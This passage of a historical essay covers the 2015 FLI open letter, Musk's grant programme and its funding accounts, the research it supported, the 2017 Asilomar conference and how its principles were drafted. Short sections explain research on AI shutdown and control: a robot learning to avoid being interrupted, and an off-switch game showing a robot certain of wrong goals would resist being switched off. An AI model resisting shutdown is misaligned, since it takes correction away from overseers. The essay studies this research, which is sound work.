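Some of the best-known people who thought fear of superintelligence premature, including Etzioni, had signed the letter. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted Etzioni's objection that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". On this view, a machine can be very good at solving problems without having any will of its own. The reply is that a machine can be dangerous without inventing its own goals if people give it a goal and enough freedom to choose the means, as with the car and its off switch.

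Others objected that human-level AI was too far away to worry about. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015), LeCun called it a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal. Bengio worried more about fear-mongering, which could drive away students and investors and might even lead "crazy people" to attack researchers. Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of Vicarious, were listed ninth and tenth among the signatories, but Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported that their company was doing nothing about superintelligence.

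Selman raised a more technical objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that outsiders underestimated how quickly problems become harder as they grow. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables, so a machine that improved its own hardware might gain little. Dietterich and Horvitz also thought an explosion conflicted with what computer scientists knew about the limits of algorithms.

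This is a good argument against unlimited growth in intelligence, but a weaker one against machines that surpass people. Human brains face the same limits, and a machine could far surpass people by finding better approximations. Dietterich and Horvitz accepted that self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability. They added that a system in charge of weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being especially intelligent. They considered the risk of losing control of a superintelligence very small and remote, but still wanted people to study it.

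Some critics went further and called the whole agenda anti-AI. The January version of the research priorities document had ended with a hope that AI would be "aligned with human interests". *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the version in AI Magazine, replaced this with a rebuttal of the charge. It also said that AI researchers had a duty to ensure that AI's effects were beneficial, but it did not assign that duty to their employers. Most of the signatories had signed before this version appeared.

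In a May 2015 Slate Star Codex post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explained why the two camps could sign the same letter. He wrote that sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem, without panic or a ban on AI research. LeCun had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for thought and precautionary measures. Alexander thought the real disagreement was about timing. If AI improved gradually, researchers could deal with problems as they arose, but a sudden leap to superintelligence would leave them only the work they had already done.

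Signatories didn't have to agree on how likely disaster was. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both support more research than the tiny amount under way in 2015. They would have disagreed about how much to spend, and about what to do if AI became powerful before the research was finished. Someone who cared only about safer cars and fairer labour markets could sign for the sake of the short-term agenda. A signer's beliefs are therefore hard to infer from the signature. Legg had said in an interview that he expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, while LeCun, four places below him on the list, doubted that anyone would achieve it in the foreseeable future.

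## Musk's $10 million for AI safety research

On 15 January 2015, four days after publishing the open letter, FLI received a promise of $10 million from Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted Musk explaining that leading AI researchers were saying safety mattered and he agreed with them. FLI would run the programme, and researchers anywhere in the world could apply. According to CSER (2015), most of the money would go to technical AI work, and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

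### From 300 applicants to 37 grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered about $6 million in the first round and took its suggested topics from the research priorities document. It wanted projects that would make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. Applicants had until 1 March to send an outline of up to 1,000 words, and those who passed that stage had until 17 May to submit a full proposal. Nearly 300 applied. According to FLI, they requested a total of $105 million, about 17 times the amount on offer.

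A review panel made the final choices in late June. On 1 July FLI named 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) put the total awarded at about $7 million.

The rules favoured small projects. FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and it capped overheads, the share a university takes for its running costs, at 15%. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) suggests that pressure to keep budgets small may have been one cause, and may also help explain why the winning projects included so little on deep learning. This gap was unfortunate because the companies later used deep learning to build their most capable systems.

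Many of the people involved knew one another, and FLI was partly funding its own circle. The two largest project grants went to Russell and Rossi, who both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Daniel Dewey, who ran much of the competition, was a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which shared the largest award overall. GiveWell disclosed that the head of MIRI, another winner, lived in a shared house with two of its analysts. The copy of GiveWell's report on Open Philanthropy's website omits the disclosures. There is no sign that anyone won unfairly, and in such a small field it would have been hard to find qualified judges with no ties to the applicants.

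### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Open Philanthropy, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made AI risk one of its priorities in March 2015. Its staff read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, one of their technical advisers, and concluded that a $6 million budget would force FLI to reject a number of promising ones. In May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

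They also had a practical reason. Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million and required FLI to pay it out at $2 million a year for three years. A project that needed money only in the first year would use part of that year's $2 million and leave the same amount unspent in each of the next two. FLI therefore couldn't fund short projects and still spend its whole budget. Open Philanthropy's money didn't have this restriction, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their costs over a longer period.

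GiveWell cared as much about how the competition went as about the extra research. This was the field's first formal call for proposals, and good academics who applied and were disappointed might have given up on the subject. Open Philanthropy also wanted a say in the selection, and got one when Amodei joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants.

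The staff had some reservations. They thought the research might turn out to be useless, a risk they saw in the whole field at that stage. They also found fewer very strong proposals than FLI's description had led them to expect, and noted that FLI had an incentive to present the competition favourably while asking them for money.

### How much did Musk pay?

The $7 million includes Open Philanthropy's contribution, so about $5.8 million of the first round came from Musk. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded ten more grants, worth $2.0 million, all for research on AGI. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams had applied and asked for $47 million. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) describes both rounds as part of Musk's original $10 million.

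The exact amounts are uncertain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s report for 2015 gives the first round as $7.1 million, but the 37 grants it lists add up to $6,704,830. FLI's current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million. Some awards may have changed after the announcement.

| | From the announced total | From the listed grants |
|---|---|---|
| First round, 2015 | $7.0 million | $6.7 million |
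| Open Philanthropy's share | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Musk's share | $5.8 million | $5.5 million |
| Second round, 2018 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Musk's total | $7.8 million | $7.5 million |
| Remainder of the $10 million | $2.2 million | $2.5 million |

In July 2015 FLI planned to spend "the remaining $4M" on whichever areas looked most promising. The 2018 round used about half of that, and there seems to be no public account of the rest. That money may have paid for running the programme, or Musk may never have given it.

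FLI's tax returns, as summarised in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show contributions of $10.4 million from all donors between 2015 and 2018. Open Philanthropy gave $350,000 in general support in 2017 and 2018, on top of its 2015 grant. If all the money passed through FLI's own accounts, Musk paid at most $8.9 million by the end of 2018. But some of it may have bypassed those accounts, since FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015 and its tax return for that year shows only $1.7 million. FLI made its grants from a donor-advised fund, an account in which another charity holds the money and pays it out on advice, and that charity may have paid some researchers directly.

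It is also unclear how Musk paid. Quartz calculated that his foundation gave away an average of $493,801 a year between 2002 and 2015. That totals less than $7 million, so the foundation cannot have paid the whole $10 million at the start. He may have paid personally or through a donor-advised fund, which does not have to name the donor behind a gift. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reported that the foundation gave FLI $4 million in 2021, but nothing connects this gift with the 2015 promise.

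The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) and *2017 Annual Report* (2018), together with its reports for 2015 and 2018, imply that it spent about $8.2 million on AI research over the four years. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's grant leaves about $7 million, most of it presumably from Musk. The public record therefore supports a figure of $7 million to $8 million but doesn't confirm the full $10 million.

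### The Oxford and Cambridge centre

The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for an AI strategy and policy research centre shared between the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make the Oxford institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human machines.

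One result was a 2016 paper by Bostrom on whether AI developers should publish their work openly. He worried that openness would let several laboratories catch up with one another, so that none could slow down for safety without falling behind. OpenAI had just started with a promise of openness.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, was the best-known technical result. If a robot earns points for moving boxes indoors and outdoors, and its operator switches it off and carries it inside whenever it rains, the robot will learn that outdoor work earns fewer points and begin to avoid it, which the operator never intended. Armstrong and Orseau worked out conditions under which such interruptions have no lasting effect on what a system learns. Some common learning algorithms already met these conditions, and others needed only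 a small change. Like the compensation scheme in the research priorities document, the method makes a system indifferent to its off switch, so the system has no reason to keep the switch working.

FLI valued the paper partly because a DeepMind researcher had co-written it, which helped make the control problem a mainstream topic. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, but the Cambridge centre is still open.

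### Learning what people want

Russell received $342,727, the largest project grant, for work on value alignment, which means giving machines goals that match what people value. In 2016 he and his Berkeley colleagues analysed an "off-switch game" and found a better answer to the control problem than making machines indifferent to being switched off.

In this game, a robot is unsure whether its owner would like its plan. Suppose it thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the owner knows whether the plan is good, the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off. This advantage shrinks if the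 owner often makes mistakes, and it disappears if the robot becomes certain about what the owner wants, so a robot that is certain but wrong would still resist being switched off.

Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to work on a weakness in Russell's approach, which assumes that people act more or less rationally. Someone might set out for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop and give in. A program that treats every choice as a true preference will conclude that this person prefers doughnuts. Evans and two colleagues built models that allow for temptation and ignorance, so that a program can infer that the person wanted the healthier meal. But the same behaviour could also come from someone who really does prefer doughnuts, and the program needs some further assumption to tell the difference.

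### Foundations and forecasts

MIRI received $250,000 for a project led by Benja Fallenstein on aligning superintelligence with human interests. The project's main result was a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Before anyone calculates the trillionth digit of π, for example, a sensible estimate of the chance that it is a 7 is one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this estimate, because the definition of π already fixes the digit, making the probability 0 or 1.

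Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market where computer programs bet on mathematical statements. They counted the prices as reasonable if no efficient trading program could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, and they found an algorithm that meets this standard. Such a reasoner can also learn to trust its own later judgments, which is relevant to whether a self-improving system can trust its successors. In its report for 2016, FLI predicted that the work could revolutionise fields like economics and game theory. There is little sign of that so far. The algorithm is much too slow to use, and the paper interests mainly theorists.

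MIRI's other grant was one of the smallest in the programme and probably among the best value. Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project to forecast when human-level AI might arrive and whether progress might come in sudden jumps. Grace (2015), *New funding for AI Impacts*, explained that this and a smaller grant would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

That year Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. Participants at the Puerto Rico conference had guessed a similar date, but the survey's question was published and its sample was much broader. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey, and in 2023 the forecast date moved earlier, to 2047. The survey is still used because repeating the same questions shows how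 expert opinion changes.

### Grantees who joined the laboratories

Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study systems that act as a human operator would have done if involved. He joined OpenAI in 2017, and that year he and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published the most influential work by anyone in the programme, a method for training a system on human judgments. People compare pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the system learns to behave in ways that program rates highly.

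This became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2022 Long Ouyang led the OpenAI paper that used it to make a language model follow instructions, and ChatGPT came from the same line of work. Ouyang had received $99,750 from FLI to work on a related problem, programs whose answers fit a request literally but miss the point. Asked for "a word that starts with the letter a", such a program might return just "a".

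OpenAI paid for the later research, and the two men might have done it without FLI's support. The method made language models more obedient but also much easier to sell, which intensified the commercial race.

Several other grantees moved to DeepMind. Ramana Kumar had received $36,750 to study how a system could reason about changes to its own code. Allan Dafoe, who studied the governance of AI, and Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Legg's doctorate, had each received $276,000 in the second round.

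### Did the programme found a field?

The main argument that the money made a difference is that it came first. Before 2015, a university computer scientist who wanted to work on AI safety had no obvious place to apply for funding. The winners included AAAI's president (Dietterich) and a past president (Manuela Veloso), which must have reassured younger researchers that the subject wouldn't damage their careers. Grantees published 43 papers by the end of 2016 and another 33 in 2017. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) restated the worries about misbehaving AI as problems that machine learning researchers could test. Amodei was its lead author, and his five coauthors included two grantees, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt.

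FLI may also have influenced public funders. Open Philanthropy reported that an official at the US National Science Foundation had contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and that Russell had pushed for wording like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

The paper counts are less impressive than they look because they include work typical of any machine learning department, such as a study of hash functions, a standard programming tool. After about 18 months of funding, Open Philanthropy's staff had become more worried about academics who relabel their existing research as safety research without changing it. They were also surprised that many projects had three-year budgets averaging only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect to pay for one graduate student.

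Dewey, who had helped to run the programme, had by then moved to Open Philanthropy and was helping to assess it. He thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Its staff were less enthusiastic about the six projects on policy and strategy, and about eight by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money. They thought at least some of the projects in each group would probably have gone ahead anyway. They had low confidence in these views because they had not studied the projects in depth.

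Larger funders also soon overtook the programme. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to a centre Russell was setting up at Berkeley, nearly as much as Musk's share of the first round. FLI itself made $26.7 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Finances*.

The programme opened the subject to university computer scientists, probably a year or two earlier than anyone else would have. It did not found the field, since MIRI and the Oxford institute had been working on the problem for years. The later money doesn't show that Musk's was unnecessary, because Open Philanthropy learned who was doing good work partly by reading FLI's applications, and it hired the man who had handled them.

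### What the gift cost and what it left out

Musk's pledge was the only financial commitment any of the five signatories made around these two meetings. He said what he would do and named an amount. FLI could publish a list of who got the money, and the recipients had to report on their progress every year. Nobody could check the 2015 letter in this way, because its signatories had not said what they would do.

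Musk's full $10 million gift was less than 0.1% of his wealth, which Forbes put at more than $10 billion in September 2014, according to Deccan Herald's *Elon Musk has a giant charity*. For someone with $100,000, the equivalent would be under $100.

The announcement of the donation set no conditions on Musk's own AI work, and he co-founded OpenAI later in 2015. OpenAI has since said that it received less than $45 million from him, which could be several times what he gave for safety research through FLI. In 2015, he would have said that OpenAI was a safety project too, since its founders wanted an alternative to Google.

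Dewey told Fortune that the grantees were like the safety engineer at a nuclear power plant, whose job is to make sure the reactor doesn't blow up while colleagues make it more efficient (Vanian, 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*). But a safety engineer works inside the plant, while most of the grantees worked at universities and non-profits, where they had no access to the companies' most advanced systems and no authority to stop anyone from building them.

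FLI no longer accepts money from companies that are trying to build AGI, and it names Musk's SpaceXAI as one of them.

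## The Asilomar conference of January 2017

FLI's second conference opened with a reception on the evening of Thursday 5 January 2017 and ended at lunch on Sunday 8 January. Researchers with FLI grants attended a two-day workshop at the same site beforehand. Conn names almost 160 attendees, about twice as many as in San Juan. The themes were much the same as in 2015: economics on Friday, human-level AI and superintelligence on Saturday, and law, policy and ethics on Sunday. Between sessions, small groups argued over a draft of what became the Asilomar principles.

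### Two years after San Juan

The big technical surprise since San Juan was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Even leading researchers had thought a machine would need another decade to master the game, according to Metz, and LeCun called such a program unlikely two weeks before DeepMind announced it. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade.

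In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, the slides for a talk at Asilomar, Bostrom (2017) used Lee as a warning about misjudging the speed of progress. After studying the games against Fan, Lee predicted that he would win "by a near landslide". He based this on the October version of the program, which had five more months to improve before their match. During the match, Lee said he felt powerless.

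Since the San Juan conference, OpenAI had been founded with a billion-dollar funding commitment and was now competing with DeepMind for researchers. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had launched the Partnership on AI, an industry body for discussing good practice. Musk, who had attended the San Juan conference as a donor to safety research, came to Asilomar as co-chair of OpenAI and a sponsor of the conference. DeepMind's founders were no longer on the scientific organising committee, although Krakovna, who now worked at DeepMind, was one of the local organisers.

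This time Google's competitors came too: LeCun from Facebook, Ng from Baidu and Kate Crawford from Microsoft, along with people from Apple and IBM. At least eight guests had posts at OpenAI, including Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Amodei. Larry Page and Eric Schmidt were among those who came from Google.

### The grantees' workshop

The workshop on 4 and 5 January was mostly a series of progress reports. Krakovna (2017) summarised it for the main conference in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, under headings such as value learning, safe self-modification and anomaly detection (detecting inputs unlike a system's training data). Tegmark (2017) recalled slide after slide of mathematical symbols in *Life 3.0*. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, joked that FLI had clearly succeeded in founding a research field, because its meetings had become boring.

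Basic questions were still open. One panel discussed whether anyone would ever build human-level AI. Another considered whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff", where takeoff means the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.

The idea behind Russell's off-switch game, that a machine should be unsure what its owner wants, impressed people. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, Scott Alexander reported that the technical guests thought this was feasible, but only if researchers rebuilt reinforcement learning from the ground up. Alexander thought this was a good argument for starting safety research early, since such an idea is much easier to adopt before a field has settled on its methods.

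Amodei gave a short talk at the workshop and joined its "red-team" panel, named after groups that attack a plan to find its weaknesses. The other members were Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Percy Liang of Stanford University and Jan Leike of DeepMind. The panel's question was what could go wrong with AGI and how to prevent it. FLI published no recording of the panel. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published seven months earlier, is the best guide to Amodei's thinking at the time. It dealt with mundane accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it can finish faster that way.

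### Nine people on superintelligence

The conference's best-known event was a Saturday afternoon panel, which FLI filmed and put on YouTube. Tegmark questioned Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom, Russell, Selman, Tallinn, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (by then at Google), the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. He began with questions they could answer with "yes", "no" or "it's complicated".

When asked whether superintelligence was possible, everyone said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No" and got a laugh. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* reports that when asked whether it would happen, Bostrom said "probably", Musk joked again and the rest said yes. Harris added that only a catastrophe or world-changing event would prevent it.

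The panel's unanimity did not show that the debate was over, though The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017) took it that way. FLI had chosen the panel, and several of its members were famous for predicting superintelligence. LeCun and Etzioni, who had been on a panel about human-level AI that morning, were not on this one. In March 2018 Etzioni told an audience in Palm Springs that among AI scientists, the case for worrying now about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument".

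Tegmark then asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom's case for early safety work largely depended on this point. Most of the panel expected years. Musk thought that once a machine matched the most inventive human, it could be "only a matter of days" before it was smarter than all of humanity combined. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) described Musk as the only exception and accused him of playing to the crowd, but Marketing AI Institute reported that others also expected days.

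Some accounts confused this gap with the time left before superintelligence arrives. Big Think, for example, presented "days to years" as the range of predictions for when it would come.

Selman questioned the question's premise. He expected machines to overtake people in some areas well before others, in "an uneven process". If so, there may be no single day when AI reaches human level and no obvious point from which to start counting.

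The panellists' longer answers on whether they wanted superintelligence were conditional. Musk said that humanity was heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilisation, so people should work out what kind of world with superintelligence they would like to live in. Harris pointed out that too little intelligence also does harm, since people still die of diseases that nobody knows how to cure. He was nevertheless worried about control, and thought people took false comfort from the idea that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away, which is reassuring only if they know that making it safe will take less time.

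Kurzweil worried that engineers might build a perfectly safe AI and a totalitarian government might still use it. The philosopher Patrick Lin named this as one of the moments that stood out for him in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), because much of the technical work was about matching a machine's goals to its owner's values, and some owners have bad values.

### Hassabis, Bostrom and Musk on avoiding a race

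*AI Superintelligence* (Pepping, 2017) lists "How to slow it down" among the panel's topics. Hassabis gave the most specific answer of any laboratory head. According to a rough, partial transcript in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, he said that the most capable developers should agree on safety procedures, or perhaps agree that they need to verify their systems and that this will "take 3 years". He thought that would be a good thing.

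When asked which problem people should tackle now, he named coordination. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish", in which developers cut safety work because it adds nothing to a system's abilities and may limit those abilities. He expected coordination to be especially hard once national governments were involved. He also thought people had given too little attention to how many such systems there should be and who would set their goals.

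Hassabis was describing what the leading developers should do, and he was one of them. But he hedged with "maybe", and in the published extract he does not say what DeepMind would do if its competitors refused to wait. The Association, which campaigns for oversight of AI, made the panel sound more decided than it was.

Bostrom thought that nobody could do much about the overall speed of AI progress, because the forces behind it were too strong. He wanted the leading developer to be far enough ahead to slow down for a few months. In his slides from the same afternoon, he put rough numbers on his earlier worry about openness. He assumed that making a finished system safe takes six months of extra work. If developers keep their methods secret, the leader might be a couple of years ahead and can do this work without losing first place. If they publish most of their work, the lead may shrink to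 a few months, so a leader that stops for six months falls behind. With complete openness there is no lead at all. The same problem arises if a safe system is at first less capable than an unsafe one.

Bostrom recommended openness from laboratories for the time being, while the leading groups prepared to coordinate or even pool their research later, built the capacity to withhold dangerous results, and made credible promises to share the benefits.

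Musk wanted almost the opposite. He feared that a small group with sole control of superintelligence could become dictators, and quoted Lord Acton's remark that freedom consists in the distribution of power. He said the future would be good if anyone who wanted AI could have it and people had a faster connection to their machines than typing. He had a commercial interest in the second condition, as a few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a start-up that aimed to link brains to computers.

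These proposals conflict. If everyone has the most advanced AI, as Musk wanted, nobody has the lead that Bostrom thought necessary for safety. But a long lead would give one developer the concentrated power that Musk feared, and Bostrom acknowledged in his slides that openness reduces this danger. An agreement like the one Hassabis suggested could avoid both problems, because nobody needs a lead if all the front-runners stop together. It would work only if every capable developer joined and kept its word, and the panel did not explain how to achieve that.

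The Association's transcript ends with an unnamed speaker reluctantly arguing for government regulators, who he says are "a bit of a buzz kill" but necessary when a product endangers the public. He mentions dealing with regulators of cars and aircraft all the time, which sounds like Musk.

### Legg, Amodei, Altman and Sutskever

The other lab leaders left a much smaller public record. Legg gave the first talk in Saturday's session on superintelligence, just before Bostrom, but FLI published neither a video nor slides. This is a pity, because few people had thought about the subject for longer, and he was chief scientist of DeepMind, which had just built AlphaGo.

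Later that afternoon he and Amodei sat on a panel about technical research with Soares, Krakovna, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Richard Mallah of FLI. They discussed what researchers could do at that point to improve the chances of a good outcome. FLI did publish a recording of this panel, but the journalists and bloggers who covered the conference were much more interested in Musk.

Altman sat on a Sunday morning panel on AI and law with Crawford, Google's general counsel Kent Walker, and the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Matt Scherer. In its programme, FLI described the session's topic as how legal systems and treaties could keep pace with AI. A video of the panel exists, but Tegmark, Alexander and Lin don't mention anything Altman said in their published accounts.

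There seems to be no public record of any contribution from Sutskever. Conn's page lists him among the guests missing from the group photograph, and the programme lists no talk or panel seat for him. He may have said a good deal in the small-group discussions, which FLI did not record for the public.

### What the "FrieNDA" hides

FLI called its confidentiality rule the "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). FLI would publish a talk only if the speaker approved. Guests could describe the conference in general terms, but FLI discouraged them from reporting who had said what, so that people could talk without worrying about being quoted.

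The public can see far more of Asilomar than of San Juan because FLI released videos of nearly all the talks and panels at the main conference, though only slides from the workshop. The small-group sessions, the meals and the Saturday banquet left almost no record. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Page all attended Asilomar, but outsiders can't tell whether any of them discussed how their companies should behave towards one another. The videos are also biased, because each speaker could veto publication and knew that competitors were in the audience.

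Alexander kept to the rule and named hardly anyone in his notes, but he described the mood. He called the conference partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". In a popular talk about breaking the taboo on the subject, the speaker told of a young researcher who had studied AI safety in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out, and later learned that the professor had been doing the same.

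The taboo against discussing long-term issues was recent. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House symposia on AI the summer before the conference and noticing how often researchers insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. Alexander thought the Asilomar timetable made it easier for such researchers to attend. FLI put an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of several days on jobs, weapons and biased algorithms, so anyone could tell colleagues they had gone for the other sessions.

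He was less sure what the applause meant. In his view, the conference did very well at making everyone believe that everyone else valued alignment research, "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". If researchers had been hiding an interest because they expected ridicule, seeing others applaud would free them to act on it, even if many in the room were only being polite. But because some of the applause may have been only polite, the conference is poor evidence of what AI researchers privately believed.

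Tegmark believed the agreement was sincere. On Sunday, he stood at the side of the auditorium during the discussion of AI and law and felt moved. In San Juan he had seen most AI researchers as people to win over, but now he felt that "we were all on the same team". Musk told him afterwards that it was amazing how AI safety had gone from a fringe issue to the mainstream in only a few years.

According to Tegmark, Musk almost declined to fund FLI's grants a week before the 2015 San Juan conference. He feared that a safety programme would give people a false sense of security, allowing reckless researchers to press ahead while paying lip service to safety.

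### Rivals in one place

The guests talked about a race to superintelligence. Alexander summarised the worry that if two teams are equally close, and the first to finish gains an overwhelming advantage, both will probably skip safety testing. Regulation could prevent this within one country, but preventing it between countries would take cooperation. Most of the guests were American or European, and they realised that they lacked comparable contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. Ng was a partial exception, as chief scientist of a Chinese company.

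People from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Facebook were already at Asilomar, so no foreign contacts were needed to bring the companies together. There is no public sign that the companies made any joint arrangement there, though individuals endorsed the principles, one of which calls on developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. CSER (2017) called the principles "a major outcome" and mentioned no other agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described a "palpable sense of shared mission" but also mentioned no other agreement. The Partnership on AI already existed before the conference.

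The closest thing to a joint product was a 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers on training systems from human judgments. Four of its six authors (Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei) had been at Asilomar. There is no evidence that the conference led to the paper, and the collaboration did not commit either laboratory to slowing down.

Lin called a culture of cooperation among AI developers a worthy goal but an immense challenge, because the field was too fragmented to count as a community. Doctors and lawyers must be trained and licensed, so their professions can set a code of ethics and define who must follow it, whereas anyone who can write code can work on AI. The lack of entry requirements is a serious obstacle to rules for the whole field, but a smaller one to the agreement Hassabis had in mind, which needed only the few most capable developers.

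Personal and commercial rivalry was probably the bigger difficulty. Musk and Page had already fallen out over AI. Testifying at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk traced the company's origin to Page calling him a "specieist", someone biased in favour of his own species (Fortune, 2026). The laboratories also needed more and more money. OpenAI has since said it realised in early 2017, around the time of the conference, that building AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

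Hassabis kept arguing for preparation. In 2018 he told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme, and that people should "use the downtime, when things are calm" to get ready for more serious problems in the decades ahead. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported his July 2026 plan for common safety checks by an American standards body, modelled on the private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street brokers. He said the heads of the other major laboratories broadly agreed. Developers would at first submit new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, whereas at Asilomar he had imagined them taking three years to verify their systems.

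## How the 23 Asilomar principles were written and what they say

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a draft of the Asilomar principles ready before its guests arrived. According to its article *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), FLI staff read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and made a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps, simplified what they could, and surveyed the people they had invited, who suggested improvements and extra principles. FLI revised the list heavily in response. Rappler quoted an earlier version of this account, in which FLI said it had started from "scores of opinions".

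The principles mostly consolidated existing proposals. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that he signed because FLI had done "something like a meta-analysis" of proposals from Stanford University, the White House, the engineers' association IEEE and others, instead of starting again.

At the conference, small groups revised the draft, adding several principles, rewording others, and sometimes producing rival versions of the same one. Scott Alexander, who joined a lunch session, wrote on Slate Star Codex that most of the drafts were "generic platitudes" and that it was hilarious to watch a room of geniuses debate them. At his table, a Harvard philosophy professor explained the moral reasoning behind each principle and led the group to what seemed, in hindsight, the obvious answer. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes and others became emotionally invested,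 and his girlfriend said some tables nearly came to blows. The arguments were probably heated because people interpreted the drafts differently.

Finally, FLI surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle. It kept 23, each with the support of at least 90% of participants. FLI does not seem to have published the detailed results, the number of respondents, or the rejected wordings.

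### The effect of a 90% threshold

Such a high threshold favours wording that people can read in different ways. Suppose 100 people vote on a principle about safety testing. Sixty want a rival laboratory to test every system before its release, 35 would accept only voluntary sharing of test results, and five want no principle on the subject. A principle requiring tests by a rival would fail with 60 votes, and one calling for voluntary sharing would fail with 35. "Developers should cooperate on safety testing" would pass with 95, because each of the two larger groups would take it to mean the policy they prefer, even though neither policy has more than 60 supporters.

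FLI applied the 90% threshold to each principle separately, so fewer than 90% of participants may have agreed with the whole list. If every principle had exactly 90% support and objections were independent, only about 9% of participants (0.9²³) would have accepted all 23. The true share was probably much higher, because objections tend to come from the same few people and some principles must have had more than 90% support.

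Almost 160 people voted, so 17 objections would have been enough to reject a wording. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and the other AI companies together had more than 17 guests, so their employees could have blocked any principle they disliked, though there is no evidence that they did. A fixed spending requirement or a limit on development would have had little chance of passing if most of them opposed it.

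FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre defended the loose wording, telling Gizmodo that vagueness was a strength at such an early stage: "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." If FLI had required only a simple majority, it could have passed more definite principles, but the sceptics in the room could then have disowned them.

### Three groups of principles

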